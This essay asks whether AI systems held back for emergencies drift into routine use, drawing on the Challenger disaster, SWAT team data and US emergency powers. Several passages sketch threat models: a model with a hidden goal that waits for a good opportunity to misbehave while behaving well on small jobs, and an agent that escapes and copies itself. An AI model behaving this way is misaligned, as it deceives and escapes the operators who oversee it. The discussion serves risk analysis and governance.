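# Keeping powerful AI systems for emergencies: whether rare use becomes routine, and which limits hold

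## What a reserved capability is and why its use might spread

A reserved capability is a tool, power or system that its holder has said is only for use in rare, specified circumstances. Governments hold emergency powers on these terms, and hospitals reserve certain antibiotics for infections that resist all others. Developers now treat some AI systems the same way, because they judge them too dangerous for everyday work but want them available for a serious need. The arrangement depends on the holder's restraint. If exceptional use gradually becomes routine, people end up living with a risk they accepted only for emergencies.

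The *operator* is the organisation that holds the capability and can decide to use it, not someone who steals it. The *trigger* is the written condition that must hold before the operator may use the capability. *Routine use* is use for ordinary work, outside the circumstances for which the operator reserved the capability. *Drift* is a rise in routine use over time, whether or not anyone decided on it.

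A couple keeps a credit card in a drawer for emergencies, which they agree means medical bills and repairs that cannot wait. In the first year they use it to pay for a new boiler. In the second they buy flights to a funeral, which the agreement doesn't cover but neither of them objects to. Then they buy flights to a wedding, and later groceries in a tight month. They never decided that the card was for groceries. In this analogy, the couple are the operator, their agreement is the trigger, the groceries are routine use and the progression is drift. If the boiler had broken three times in one winter, they would have used the card more often without any drift. Rewriting the agreement to include groceries would not remove the drift, because drift is measured against what they first reserved the card for.

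### Why keep a dangerous AI system at all

Operators have reasons to keep an AI system that is too dangerous for everyday work, rather than delete it or never build it. The most familiar is urgent cyber defence. A model that finds software weaknesses faster than people can is dangerous in an attacker's hands, but very useful to defenders who must fix those weaknesses before attackers exploit them. For this reason, Anthropic, an AI company, at first gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations that could use it for patching, as Mike Masnick (2026) recounted on the technology site Techdirt.

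Another AI might also cause the emergency. If a hostile or runaway system were copying itself across networks, human responders could be too slow to trace it, and only a comparable system might be fast enough.

Another idea is to use a powerful AI for a single decisive task. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign against building superintelligent AI, describe a version of this in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Years ago, senior people in the field suggested to them that a powerful AI with strong rhetorical skills could persuade politicians worldwide to ban dangerous AI development. The system would need to succeed only once. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the plan, partly on ethical grounds and partly because they doubt that a system able to do this could be safe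 to switch on.

### Function creep, and why the phrase is an accusation

Scholars of surveillance and technology law call the spread of a system beyond its first purpose "function creep". Hundreds of publications use the phrase each year, but in *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) found that nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity".

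Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, imagines a city that puts video cameras on street lamps to catch street criminals and records over the tapes every day. Later the city starts to keep the tapes permanently and adds face recognition. Each step looks like an upgrade to the same cameras, but together they change what the cameras are for (their "proper activity"), from recording a street to being able to follow particular people. Because this change of kind looks like a change of degree, people who would have objected may never get the occasion to do so.

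Koops also notes that "function creep" is pejorative, so anyone who uses the phrase is making a criticism and needs to argue for it. Much spread is useful innovation. Doctors, for example, first gave aspirin for pain and later, after open trials, to prevent heart attacks. For Koops, spread is creep when it changes the system's function in kind and people have not sufficiently acknowledged that the change needs discussion, so a critic has to show both. Drift, by contrast, is only a count of routine uses. It can rise because an operator has grown careless or because experience has shown that the original limits were too tight. Telling these causes apart takes evidence about what the extra uses did and whether anyone had to defend them.

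Scholars disagree about how far the technology itself causes such spread. An essay from the AI Now Institute treats function creep as normal for algorithmic systems, since the ability to take on new functions is one of their core features. *Reassembling surveillance creep*, by Bøge and Lauritsen, contrasts the idea that surveillance technologies spread automatically, by a logic of their own, with the work of Dahl and Sætnan, who trace creep to creative users. Both views partly fit a general-purpose AI model. The model can do a huge range of jobs from the day its developer finishes it, so a new use needs no new engineering, but somebody still has to decide to ask for it.

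### A simple decision rule

A rough rule for that decision is that the operator uses the system when

B > C + p × L

where B is the benefit of this use over the next best tool, C is the cost of using the system (money and staff time, but also the trouble of getting permission and facing criticism), p is the chance of disaster as the operator perceives it, and L is the loss that a disaster would bring. Few operators will ever write this down. Its use is to show where the various pressures act.

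Suppose an operator measures all gains and losses in one invented unit. A disaster would be a loss of 1,000,000, and staff put its chance at 1 in 10,000 per use, so each use carries an expected loss of 100. Running the system takes another 20, so using it in an emergency is worthwhile only if it saves more than 120. An emergency in which it would save 5,000 easily qualifies. An ordinary job worth 30 does not. It would have to be worth more than 170, because staff who use the system when the trigger has not been met can expect a reprimand, which they count as a loss of 50.

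C falls over the years because the operator has already paid for secure servers and trained its people. Volokh's camera example shows how a lower cost alone can change a decision. In his made-up electorate, 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without archiving or face recognition, and 60% like the full system, but three in ten of the voters in the last two groups object to the price. A proposal for the full system from scratch gets 42% of the vote and fails, while a proposal for cameras alone gets 56%. Once the cameras are up, adding archiving and face recognition costs nothing more and gets 60%, although no voter has changed their mind about surveillance. An AI company is not an electorate, but Volokh's remark that the "we" who draw a line and the "we" who later decide whether to keep it are often different people still applies.

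Precedent also lowers C, because an operator has to defend the first unusual use but can justify the tenth by citing the other nine. Volokh adds that people tolerate small changes because opposing each one seems petty. A looser reading of the trigger removes the penalty for a breach, because the same ordinary job stops being a violation if "an attack under way" comes to mean "an attack that might happen". Rivals raise B, because when a competitor uses its own dangerous system for daily work, an operator that abstains falls behind, and the benefit of each use grows by the loss it avoids. Every use that ends well also makes the next one look safer, which lowers p.

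| Cause of drift | Term it moves | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up costs already paid | C (running the system) | 20 | 5 |
| Precedent and a looser reading of the trigger | C (penalty for a breach) | 50 | 0 |
| Rivals' use | B | 30 | 60 |
| Confidence from safe uses | p × L | 100 | 10 |

At first, the ordinary job brought a benefit of 30, below the bar of 170. Later it brings 60 and the bar has fallen to 15, so the operator goes ahead. But if the true chance of disaster has stayed at 1 in 10,000, the bar should be 105, and the operator loses 45 on average each time without noticing until the disaster happens.

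Perceived risk is the main reason the ordinary job fails here. Even without the last row, it fails, 60 against 105. The exact figures aren't evidence, but the pattern should be fairly general. If the operator reserved a system *because* it is dangerous, p × L was already the largest term, so a change in belief about p can undo the reserve by itself. The estimate of L may also be too low, since an operator may count only its own losses.

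### Normalization of deviance

The best-known account of how p falls comes from the American space shuttle. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* relates that the sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger as a case of misconduct, in which managers under pressure had broken the rules. From the records, she found that NASA had followed its clear procedure for decisions, and that the problem was a change in what the engineers considered an acceptable risk.

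The space shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals, called O-rings, that kept hot gas from escaping. On some flights the gas eroded the seals, and engineers could inspect the damage only after the shuttle came back. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, describes how these warnings came to seem less serious. When a flight with damage was followed, after repairs, by one with little or none, engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Some incidents were so odd that nobody expected them to happen again. Eventually damage became so common that engineers took it as a sign that the machine was working as predicted. Each safe return strengthened their belief that the flaw did not threaten the flight. Vaughan calls this process, in which an organisation comes to treat a departure from its own standards as normal, the *normalization of deviance*.

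Formal review did not stop NASA from getting used to known risks. Its four-tier Flight Readiness Review was adversarial and open to all, but the reviewers depended on the project groups for their engineering analysis and approved what those groups had already accepted. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the wing. NASA staff had grown comfortable with foam strikes in much the same way.

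The shuttle case is limited as evidence about reserved capabilities, because NASA never meant the shuttle for rare use and wanted to fly it more. The case shows very well how experts' estimate of a danger can fall while the danger stays the same, but it does not show that a lower estimate leads an operator to abandon a reserve. It comes close in one detail, which is that NASA declared the shuttle "operational" after its fourth experimental flight, although in Vaughan's judgement it was still experimental.

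### What a run of safe uses can prove

Challenger followed 24 launches without a failure. How much should 24 successes reassure anyone? Less than it feels like, and the arithmetic is short.

If each use of a system carries a chance p of disaster and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 10,000, that chance is about 0.2% for 20 uses, 9.5% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000. An operator that keeps the system for twenty emergencies therefore runs a small risk, but if the system enters daily work and is used 10,000 times, a disaster is more likely than not, even though each use is no more dangerous than before.

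The same calculation can show how much per-use risk a safe record rules out. After 50 safe uses, solving (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05 gives a per-use risk, p, of about 6%. If the risk were higher than that, there would have been at least a 95% chance of a disaster by now, so an operator can rule out higher risks with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Dividing 3 by the number of safe uses gives roughly the same answer. NASA's 24 safe launches ruled out only a risk above about 12% per flight.

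So a few dozen good outcomes do not support the step in the table where staff cut their estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. The operator would need roughly 30,000 safe uses to exclude a risk above even 1 in 10,000, and if the risk were 1 in 10,000, it would have a 95% chance of causing the disaster within that many uses. An operator cannot establish that such a system is safe enough merely by using it. It needs other evidence, from testing, from an understanding of how the system works, or from near misses such as the eroded O-rings, which a tally of disasters leaves out.

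### When one use could be enough

All of this assumes that uses are independent and alike, as with rolls of a die. That was not true of the Challenger launch. Engineers at the booster manufacturer, citing data from earlier flights, advised against launching below 53°F, and it was 36°F at lift-off. The earlier launches gave little evidence about whether such a cold one would be safe. Similarly, an operator who used a reserved AI system for fifty quiet afternoons of office work would learn little about how it behaves in an emergency, with wide access and no time for checks.

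AI adds a further difficulty because every use draws on the same model, so any flaw in the model is present every time. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a system has acquired a goal its developers don't know about and will act on it at the first real opportunity. The chance of disaster is then 1% whether the system gets one such opportunity or 10,000, because it either has the flaw or does not. Cutting 10,000 such uses to twenty therefore does not reduce this danger, which depends on whether the operator switches the system on at all. Even a practice drill would count as a first use if it were realistic enough.

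The problem would be worse if the system could tell good opportunities to misbehave from poor ones, since it might behave well through any number of small jobs and its safe record would be almost worthless as evidence. A disaster could also continue after the session ended, because an AI agent that escaped and copied itself would keep acting even if the operator never used the system again.

How much rare use reduces risk depends on the kind of failure. Ordinary accidents and staff misjudgements can happen afresh on each job, so fewer uses reduce their risk proportionately. But rare use may do almost nothing to reduce the risk from a hidden flaw that needs only one chance to cause harm. Nobody can yet say with confidence how an advanced system's total risk divides between the two, so an operator that quotes a single per-use figure is making an assumption about that division.

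### The case that consequential uses spread slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a good reason to doubt that rare use would quickly become routine. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that organisations take decades to adopt new technology where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier collected about 50 examples of organisations using machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still used decades-old statistical methods, mainly regression. A major reason was safety, since complex models fail in ways that testing does not catch. For example, the company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, which used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as an input, looked accurate in the company's own validation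 but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

They also cite electric power, which took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures because owners had to redesign their factories around it. More recent figures fit this pattern, at least loosely. In a McKinsey survey from 2026, covered in The Tribune's *AI growth outpacing infrastructure, organisational change, creating new bottlenecks*, 89% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business, but only 46% had moved past the pilot stage.

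Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that competition need not favour reckless companies. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did well, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think races to the bottom on safety are common in history and end once regulators make companies bear the consequences of their carelessness.

This is strong evidence about how technology spreads through an economy, and a reason not to assume that drift is inevitable. It applies less directly to a single operator that already owns the system, because that operator has done the buying, the installing and much of the learning that slow other organisations down. Outside regulators, such as the American agency that supervises medical devices, also often set the "speed limits" that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and an operator that writes and enforces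 its own trigger has no outside regulator to slow it down. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis. Even if drift takes fifteen years, the operator still reaches the same 10,000 uses.

### Harmless tasks that need dangerous abilities

Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different objection to keeping an AI system in reserve, which applies even if the operator never lets rare use become routine. They argue that limiting a system to harmless-looking tasks does not limit the danger, because those tasks can already require dangerous abilities.

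Their main example is the AI that would talk politicians into a ban. It would only talk, without robots or a laboratory, but its listeners would know its reputation and be on their guard. To persuade them, it would have to work out how each person might react and use those reactions to bring about an unlikely result. A system that can do this can probably think most of what humans can think. Developers cannot limit that ability to persuasion, because they grow such systems by training rather than designing them part by part. Their comparison is with an AI trained to drive red cars, which will also drive blue ones.

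Yudkowsky and Soares consider giving an AI a task narrow enough to be safe. It would only write mathematical proofs, which a simple trusted program would then check, so people would hardly need to deal with its output. In reply, they ask which theorem would stop the next developer from building something lethal, and they say that nobody has given them a good answer. They suspect that whatever makes a system powerful enough to settle a crisis also makes it general enough to be dangerous.

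The argument is strongest for the single decisive task, where the operator by assumption needs something extraordinary. It is weaker for more modest emergencies, and its authors say only that they have failed to find a plan both narrow and effective, which does not show that none exists. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute an earlier step. They distinguish a system's capability from its power to change its surroundings, and they think people can keep that power small as capability grows, for instance by giving a system access only to what its job requires. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such limits would hold against a sufficiently capable system.

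A model used for cyber defence must be able to find holes in software to close them, so a rule that permits only patching leaves that dangerous ability intact. The rule can still restrict which networks the model can access and how often anyone runs it. Those restrictions help a lot if a disaster would require wide access or many attempts, but very little if the model could escape in a single session.

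## Police SWAT teams in the United States

SWAT teams (short for "special weapons and tactics") are police squads with military-style weapons and training. American police departments set up most of them in the late 1960s and early 1970s to deal with riots, terrorism, snipers, hostage-taking and armed people who had barricaded themselves in. By the mid-1990s, departments were using them mostly to search homes for drugs. The original limit was an unwritten common understanding of what the teams were for, and each department decided which jobs were "high-risk" enough.

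### From hostage-taking to drug searches

In 1996 the criminal-justice researchers Kraska and Kappeler sent a questionnaire to every non-federal US police agency that served at least 50,000 people and employed at least 100 officers. *Militarizing American Police* (1997) reports that 548 of the 690 agencies (79%) replied. Of those, 89% had a SWAT team by 1995, up from 59% in 1982.

The average team also went out much more often, rising from about 13 times a year in the early 1980s to four times as often by 1995. Among the 193 departments that had a team throughout and gave figures for every year, the average rose from 13 to 83. Departments reported these numbers themselves, in some cases 15 years later, and those with complete records may have been busier than the rest. But errors of memory are unlikely to explain a rise this large.

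Of the 25,201 call-outs that departments reported for 1995, 76% were for warrants, mostly drug raids. Hostage-taking accounted for 3.6%, terrorism for less than 0.1%, and barricaded people for 13% or 15% (the published percentage and count disagree). About 490 of the responding departments had a team, so there were about 12 non-warrant call-outs per team, close to the 13 call-outs of all kinds per team in the early 1980s. This suggests that emergencies contributed very little to the growth in call-outs, though the comparison is rough because the set of departments changed and some teams were already serving warrants in the early 1980s.

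Later figures look similar. *War Comes Home* (2014), by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning organisation, covers about 800 deployments by 20 police agencies in 2011 and 2012. According to JURIST's *ACLU report criticizes increased police militarization* (2014), 79% were to carry out search warrants and 7% were for hostage-takers, barricades or active shooters. The sample was not random, so these percentages describe only those 20 agencies. But Kraska and Kappeler had found nearly the same share of warrant work in a much broader survey, so the choice of agencies probably doesn't explain the pattern.

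Measured against the teams' first purpose, this is drift, though not necessarily a mistake, because searching an armed dealer's home can be dangerous.

### Why departments used the teams more

One explanation is that a department with a standing team finds work for it. It has already paid for the rifles, vehicles and training, and a squad that trains all year but goes out once a month looks like a waste of money. The officers may also want the work. Kraska and Kappeler found that team members saw themselves as an elite, and that most teams that had previously only responded to emergencies enthusiastically began serving warrants.

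But idleness can't be the whole explanation, because teams had just as little to do from 1980 to 1983 and the average stayed flat. Some small departments have kept a team for years and hardly used it. In Maryland, 19 of the 40 agencies with a team sent it out ten times or fewer in the year to June 2011, and four never did, according to counts in the Maryland Statistical Analysis Center's *Second Report to the State of Maryland* (2011). A standing team is easy to use more often, but someone still has to find jobs for it. To isolate the effect of idleness, researchers would have to compare full-time teams with teams whose members do ordinary police work between emergencies.

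The "war on drugs" of the late 1980s gave SWAT teams work, and many were soon carrying out between 200 and 700 raids a year. Police don't control how many people take hostages, but they can produce drug cases by looking for them. A trigger therefore limits use when it depends on an outside event, such as a hostage-taking, but not when the operator can meet it through its own efforts.

Judges had to approve most of these searches, but that did little to limit the use of SWAT teams, because a warrant authorises a search and the police choose who carries it out. *Prior approval*, a rule that someone other than the user must agree before each use, applied to the search but not to the decision to send a SWAT team.

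The evidence about money is weaker. Several commanders told Kraska and Kappeler that assets seized in raids sometimes paid for new SWAT equipment. This created a financial motive, but the interviews don't show how many raids it caused. Maryland teams later seized property in more than 80% of deployments, but that figure includes drugs and stolen goods, so it is little evidence of profit. Two departments admitted paying for SWAT patrols with federal grants meant for community policing. Two cases can't establish that grants drove a national trend, and these grants were not for drug enforcement.

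Free military equipment is the most visible of the proposed causes, but the case that it led to more deployments is weak. The political scientist Jonathan Mummolo partly blames federal equipment and money for the spread of militarised policing. However, *Militarization fails to enhance police safety or reduce crime* (Mummolo 2018) notes that the public records of equipment transfers cover only one of several supply programmes and appear incomplete. The records also list what a department received without showing how it used the equipment.

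About one team in ten had kept to its original purpose, and seven departments had recently cut their deployments sharply. Kraska and Kappeler phoned those seven to ask why. The departments said that teams had killed or wounded innocent people, sometimes at the wrong address, or that officers had shot one another. The chiefs described the cuts as temporary.

A large department in the southwest had also cut back, after carrying out 500 drug raids a year. Its captain remembered a shoot-out in which police bullets went through a wall and hit a baby's crib in the next flat, whose occupants were out. Former members of the SWAT team then formed a separate narcotics squad, which took over the warrants, so counting only the original team's deployments would have made the cutback look successful. This is *substitution*, a shift to another risky tool when an operator restricts the first one.

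### Maryland's reporting law

In July 2008, a sheriff's SWAT team in Prince George's County, Maryland, raided the home of the mayor of Berwyn Heights, looking for a package of drugs addressed to the house, according to the Maryland General Assembly's notes on the bill that followed. The raid was a mistake, and the team killed the mayor's two Labradors. According to Reason's *SWAT Stats*, Maryland then became the first state to make every police department report how often it used its SWAT team and why.

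From July 2009, Maryland required each police agency with a SWAT team to report twice a year where it had sent the team, on what legal authority and for what kind of crime. Agencies also had to report the results, including arrests, seizures, forced entries, shots fired and any injuries to people or animals. The law did not limit when police could use a team. If an agency still had not reported 30 days after a reminder, officials would inform the governor and a legislative committee. The text in Justia's *2013 Maryland Code* (2013) mentions no further penalty. Maryland is therefore a good test of whether publicity alone limits use. It is a better test than the FBI's searches of foreign-intelligence data for information about Americans, because the public counts of those searches came with other restrictions.

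| Year to 30 June | SWAT deployments in Maryland |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,618 |
| 2011 | 1,641 |
| 2012 | 1,651 |
| 2013 | 1,650 |
| 2014 | 1,689 |

These totals come from the state's annual reports, ending with the Maryland Statistical Analysis Center's *Fourth Report to the State of Maryland* (2014) and *Fifth Report to the State of Maryland* (2014). Deployments rose by 4% over the period, and about nine in ten were for search warrants throughout. Publicity did not bring the number down, though it may have slowed the increase. There is no statewide count from before July 2009, so the earlier trend is unknown.

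The reporting form also left out the most useful question, which is why ordinary officers could not have done the job. In 2011 the Maryland Statistical Analysis Center said that all the teams had gone to "extremely dangerous or violent situations", but it had collected no measure of danger to support this. Police Magazine (2010) reported that the Prince George's County police department's own SWAT unit made 195 entries in the second half of 2009, and that 105 of them concerned misdemeanours and less serious felonies. These lesser charges make the Center's claim about all the teams hard to believe, although they don't prove that the addresses were safe.

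Maryland's reporting law had a *sunset*, a date on which it would end unless lawmakers renewed it, and it expired on 30 June 2014. The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 338* (2015) proposed bringing the reporting duty back, but the state did not restore it until 2021. The SWAT teams had no end date, so police could keep using them after the reporting duty ended. The state's figures don't show how police used the teams in the seven years between.

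### Whether a SWAT team makes a search safer

Police defend using SWAT teams to serve warrants as a safety measure. In Montgomery County, where 93% of deployments were for search warrants, the department told the Montgomery County Sentinel that many situations call for the team. The safety argument is reasonable, because if officers have to enter an armed suspect's home, a well-drilled squad in body armour might persuade him to surrender, or make fewer mistakes if he doesn't.

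Mummolo tested the broader claim that SWAT teams protect officers and reduce violent crime. He used data on about 9,000 American police agencies from 2000, 2004 and 2008, during which time 29% of them gained or lost a team. He compared changes over time in agencies that acquired a team with changes in agencies that did not. This removes the effect of lasting differences between agencies, such as those between a violent city and a quiet suburb.

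Violent crime rose by 6.5% on average after an agency acquired a SWAT team. Allowing each agency its own trend lowered the estimate to 4.3%, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect on officer deaths was close to zero. Assaults on officers did not clearly fall, and in one version of the analysis, assaults without injury rose by 3.2%.

Mummolo then used Maryland's records of about 8,200 deployments to test whether crime or attacks on officers changed in months when an agency sent its team out more. He found no detectable effect. He estimated that 10% more deployments would change any of these outcomes by less than 1%, and the results were similar when he looked only at barricades.

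Mummolo cautions that departments do not acquire SWAT teams at random. One that expects more violence may form a team for that reason, which would make teams look less useful than they are. Maryland may also not be typical. When he gave larger agencies more weight, small falls in assaults on officers appeared in the Maryland data. Mummolo (2020) later pointed to two further analyses, from a different data source, that reached broadly similar conclusions.

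This evidence doesn't fully answer the police argument, which is about individual searches, because Mummolo compared agencies and months. Officers face assaults in all kinds of work, so a SWAT team could make a few hundred searches safer without visibly changing a department's yearly total of assaults. Maryland teams fired shots in 1.2% of deployments, and officers were injured in 0.4%. These low rates could mean that SWAT teams make dangerous searches safe, or that most of the searches were never very dangerous. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar warrants served by SWAT teams and by ordinary officers.

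The answer also depends on what police would do instead. Sending a SWAT team may well be safer than having patrol officers break down the same door, but more dangerous than arresting the suspect in the street and searching the empty house. Some commanders Kraska and Kappeler interviewed stressed that drug raids were highly dangerous for officers and residents because the police themselves created the confrontation.

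The safety argument is therefore plausible for some searches, but the evidence doesn't show that it justifies using SWAT teams mainly for searches. Mummolo accepts that the teams may be necessary in violent emergencies. In the Cato Institute's *Militarization Fails to Enhance Police Safety or Reduce Crime*, a short version of his study, he suggests police could restrict them to those emergencies with little or no loss of safety.

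Much of the harm from wide deployment fell on people outside the police. Maryland agencies deployed SWAT teams more often in areas with a higher share of Black residents. In the three large jurisdictions where Mummolo could control for local crime rates, a 10% higher share of Black residents was associated with about 10.5% more deployments per resident.

### Counts and rules since 2020

The restored reporting law has produced much worse data than the original. *2022 Discrepancies in SWAT Team and No-Knock Warrant Data Reporting*, an unsigned paper submitted to Maryland legislators in 2025, lists four official totals for deployments in 2022, ranging from 256 to 629. The figure for Prince George's County on the state's online dashboard went from 1 to 131 between December 2024 and February 2025.

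Maryland introduced a new reporting template for 2024 and counted 1,071 deployments that year, according to the Governor's Office of Crime Prevention and Policy's *SWAT Team Deployment and No-Knock Search Warrants 2024 Report* (2025). That is 37% below the total for the year to June 2014. Deployments may have fallen, but given the confusion over 2022, the lower count could also reflect missing reports.

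If the fall is real, publicity is only one possible cause, because Maryland has also changed its rules. In 2021 it revised its law on no-knock warrants, which let police enter without announcing themselves. Police used 41 of these warrants in 2024, down from 59 in 2023. State regulations, as published in Justia's *Code of Maryland Regulations*, also require a team to write a threat assessment before each deployment. This requirement comes closer to a real trigger than the old reporting form did, although the team makes the assessment itself.

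Official descriptions of the teams have changed to reflect what they do. Maryland law still defines a SWAT team as a unit trained for "unusually dangerous or violent situations", but the governor's office adds in a footnote to that definition in its reporting guide, *SWAT Team and No-Knock Search Warrants*, revised in February 2026, that a team's duties can include "non-emergency situations". A bill before the Maryland General Assembly (2026) proposed to limit searches to the hours between 8 a.m. and 7 p.m. and require officers to announce themselves before entering, but those provisions would not change which officers police send.

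## National emergency powers and their time limits

Maryland set an end date for its SWAT reporting duty but not for the SWAT teams. Under American law on national emergencies, by contrast, the exceptional powers themselves expire unless someone renews them, so that law is a good test of whether an expiry date keeps rare use from becoming routine.

A president who declares a national emergency gains powers that Congress wrote in advance for crises that leave no time to pass a new law. These powers include deploying troops and freezing people's assets without a judge's approval. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein (2025) counts 137 legal provisions that a declaration unlocks. Goitein works at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that wants Congress to restrict these powers.

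### The National Emergencies Act of 1976

In the early 1970s Senator Charles Mathias discovered that President Truman's 1950 declaration of emergency, from the start of the Korean War, was still in force. The government was using it to fight in Vietnam (Goitein, 2024, *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers*, Senate testimony). A Senate committee followed up his discovery and found three more emergencies still in force. One was Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933, and the other two were Richard Nixon's, declared over a postal strike and over currency and foreign trade (Little, History website). All four had outlasted their causes because no rule required them to end.

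The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the four national emergencies then in effect and set limits on new ones. The president must publish each declaration and name the powers he intends to use. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and every six months each house of Congress must meet to consider a vote on ending it. As passed, the Act also let Congress end an emergency at any time by a concurrent resolution, which needed a simple majority in each house and no presidential signature. But the Act does not define an emergency, so in practice the president decides what counts as one.

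### What the yearly renewal achieved

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. About 47 were still in force, and half of those were more than eleven years old. The oldest dates from November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property. If every declaration had lapsed after its first year, about two would have been in force at any one time.

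The president can renew an emergency by publishing a short notice in the government's official journal. Letting it lapse can mean lifting sanctions on a hostile government and having to defend that decision. Renewal has therefore become the default, as Goitein told the Senate in testimony quoted by the Cato Institute, and emergencies have lasted close to a decade on average. Some renewals look almost automatic. President Obama ended the main provisions of the 2003 Iraq emergency in 2014 but left the emergency itself in place, and President Trump renewed it again in May 2026. In 2018, the renewal notice for a 1995 Iran emergency came two months late, so the emergency had technically lapsed, but the notice continued it anyway.

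Nearly all the surviving emergencies rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). It lets the president block transactions and freeze assets in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. According to Goitein, presidents have treated it since 1977 as a general power to impose sanctions, and Congress has largely gone along. Sanctions may often be good policy, but using them as a standard tool of diplomacy makes routine use of a power that Congress reserved for emergencies.

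### How Chadha weakened Congress's review

In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress could not overturn the executive's decisions by a resolution that bypasses the president. Two years later Congress amended the emergencies law to require a joint resolution to end an emergency, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

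Mathias, who sponsored the amendment, thought it would make little practical difference, because there would be an impasse either way if a majority in Congress wanted to end an emergency and the president disagreed. The votes of 2019 suggest he was wrong. Trump had declared an emergency at the southern border to pay for a wall that Congress had refused to fund. Both houses voted to end it, he vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of an override. Under the 1976 rule, those first votes in the two houses would have ended the emergency. Some members may have voted yes because they knew a veto would follow, but the resolution passed the Senate by 18 votes.

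| Emergency and date of vote | House | Senate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern border, February–March 2019 | 245–182 | 59–41 | Vetoed |
| Southern border, September 2019 | 236–174 | 54–41 | Vetoed |
| COVID-19, March 2022 | No vote | 48–47 | Continued |
| COVID-19, November 2022 | No vote | 62–36 | Continued |
| Five sanctions emergencies, July 2023 | At most 30 in favour | No vote | Continued |
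| COVID-19, February–March 2023 | 229–197 | 68–23 | Ended |

These figures come from the Congressional Research Service's guide *National Emergencies Act* (2025). The usual complaint about *Chadha* explains why contested emergencies survive, but it doesn't explain most of the 47. In July 2023, about 390 members voted against ending each of the emergencies behind sanctions over Congo, Libya, Iraq, Yemen and Syria. Congress wanted those sanctions, so the old rule would not have ended the emergencies either.

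Congress has also largely ignored its duty to review each emergency every six months. A Senate committee chaired by Frank Church, who had helped draft the law, reviewed the Iran emergency twice in 1980. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of another such meeting between then and 2005. Both houses appear to read the duty as permission to vote if somebody proposes it. By February 2025, members had introduced only 16 resolutions to end an emergency, and one had become law.

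Even the right to force a vote has proved easy to remove, because each house controls its own procedure. In 2021 the House switched off the fast-track rules for resolutions against the COVID-19 emergency. According to Reason's *The House Just Reclaimed Its Tariff Power From Trump* (2026), it did something similar for tariffs in March 2025 by changing what counted as a "day" in its calendar, so that the deadlines for a vote could not run out.

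### Four decades of restraint, and its end

Outside IEEPA, presidents rarely used most of these powers for a long time. Before 2019 they made only five other declarations under the Act. Goitein, a critic of the system, accepts that all five answered sudden events, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Hurricane Katrina. The formal limits on these powers were as weak as those on sanctions. Their use stayed rare mostly because presidents restrained themselves, and perhaps also because they had less everyday need for them.

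That restraint depended on each new president choosing to keep it. When Trump declared the border emergency in 2019, he said he "didn't need to do this" but wanted the wall faster. In 2022 President Biden used emergency powers to try to cancel student debt after Congress had failed to act, and the Supreme Court later stopped him. Goitein thinks Trump's declaration made it easier for later presidents to use emergency powers this way. That is plausible, but two cases aren't enough to establish that the first led to the second.

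Trump declared nine national emergencies in the first eight months of his second term. The average from 1981 until that term began was about seven every four years, according to an analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review. In *One Emergency After Another*, Diamond (2026) counted executive orders and proclamations that mention an emergency and do not rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Trump issued roughly as many of these in one year as any president since 2000 had issued in a whole presidency. The count includes several orders about the same emergency and misses actions by agencies, so it only roughly measures how often presidents use emergency powers. Diamond also works for an organisation that campaigns on environmental law. But the increase is very large, and no crisis on the scale of the pandemic accounts for it.

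His main example is the energy emergency that Trump declared on his first day back in office, citing insufficient production. Agencies used it to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews while the administration was blocking wind power. In January 2026 Trump renewed it for a year without giving further reasons.

Comparisons between countries offer some indirect evidence that generous emergency powers invite misuse. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt assume that governments weigh the benefits and drawbacks of declaring an emergency. They scored the emergency provisions found in about nine in ten constitutions on matters such as who may declare an emergency and whether the government may then suspend rights or censor the press. In *Emergencies* (2022), they found that more people died in natural disasters of a given severity where the constitution gave the executive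 more advantages. They thought the most plausible explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. They also found that basic rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare.

This fits the idea that governments declare more emergencies when they gain more from doing so, but deaths are an indirect measure of a government's motives. Countries with generous emergency clauses may also have weaker public services or less accountable rulers, and a statistical comparison can only partly adjust for such differences.

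### Emergencies that ended

Presidents have ended many sanctions emergencies themselves once circumstances changed. The emergency over apartheid South Africa lasted from 1985 to 1991, and the one over Haiti from 1991 to 1994. Other emergencies ended when a new president disagreed with the old one. Biden ended the border emergency on the day he took office, and Trump reinstated it on the day he returned to office.

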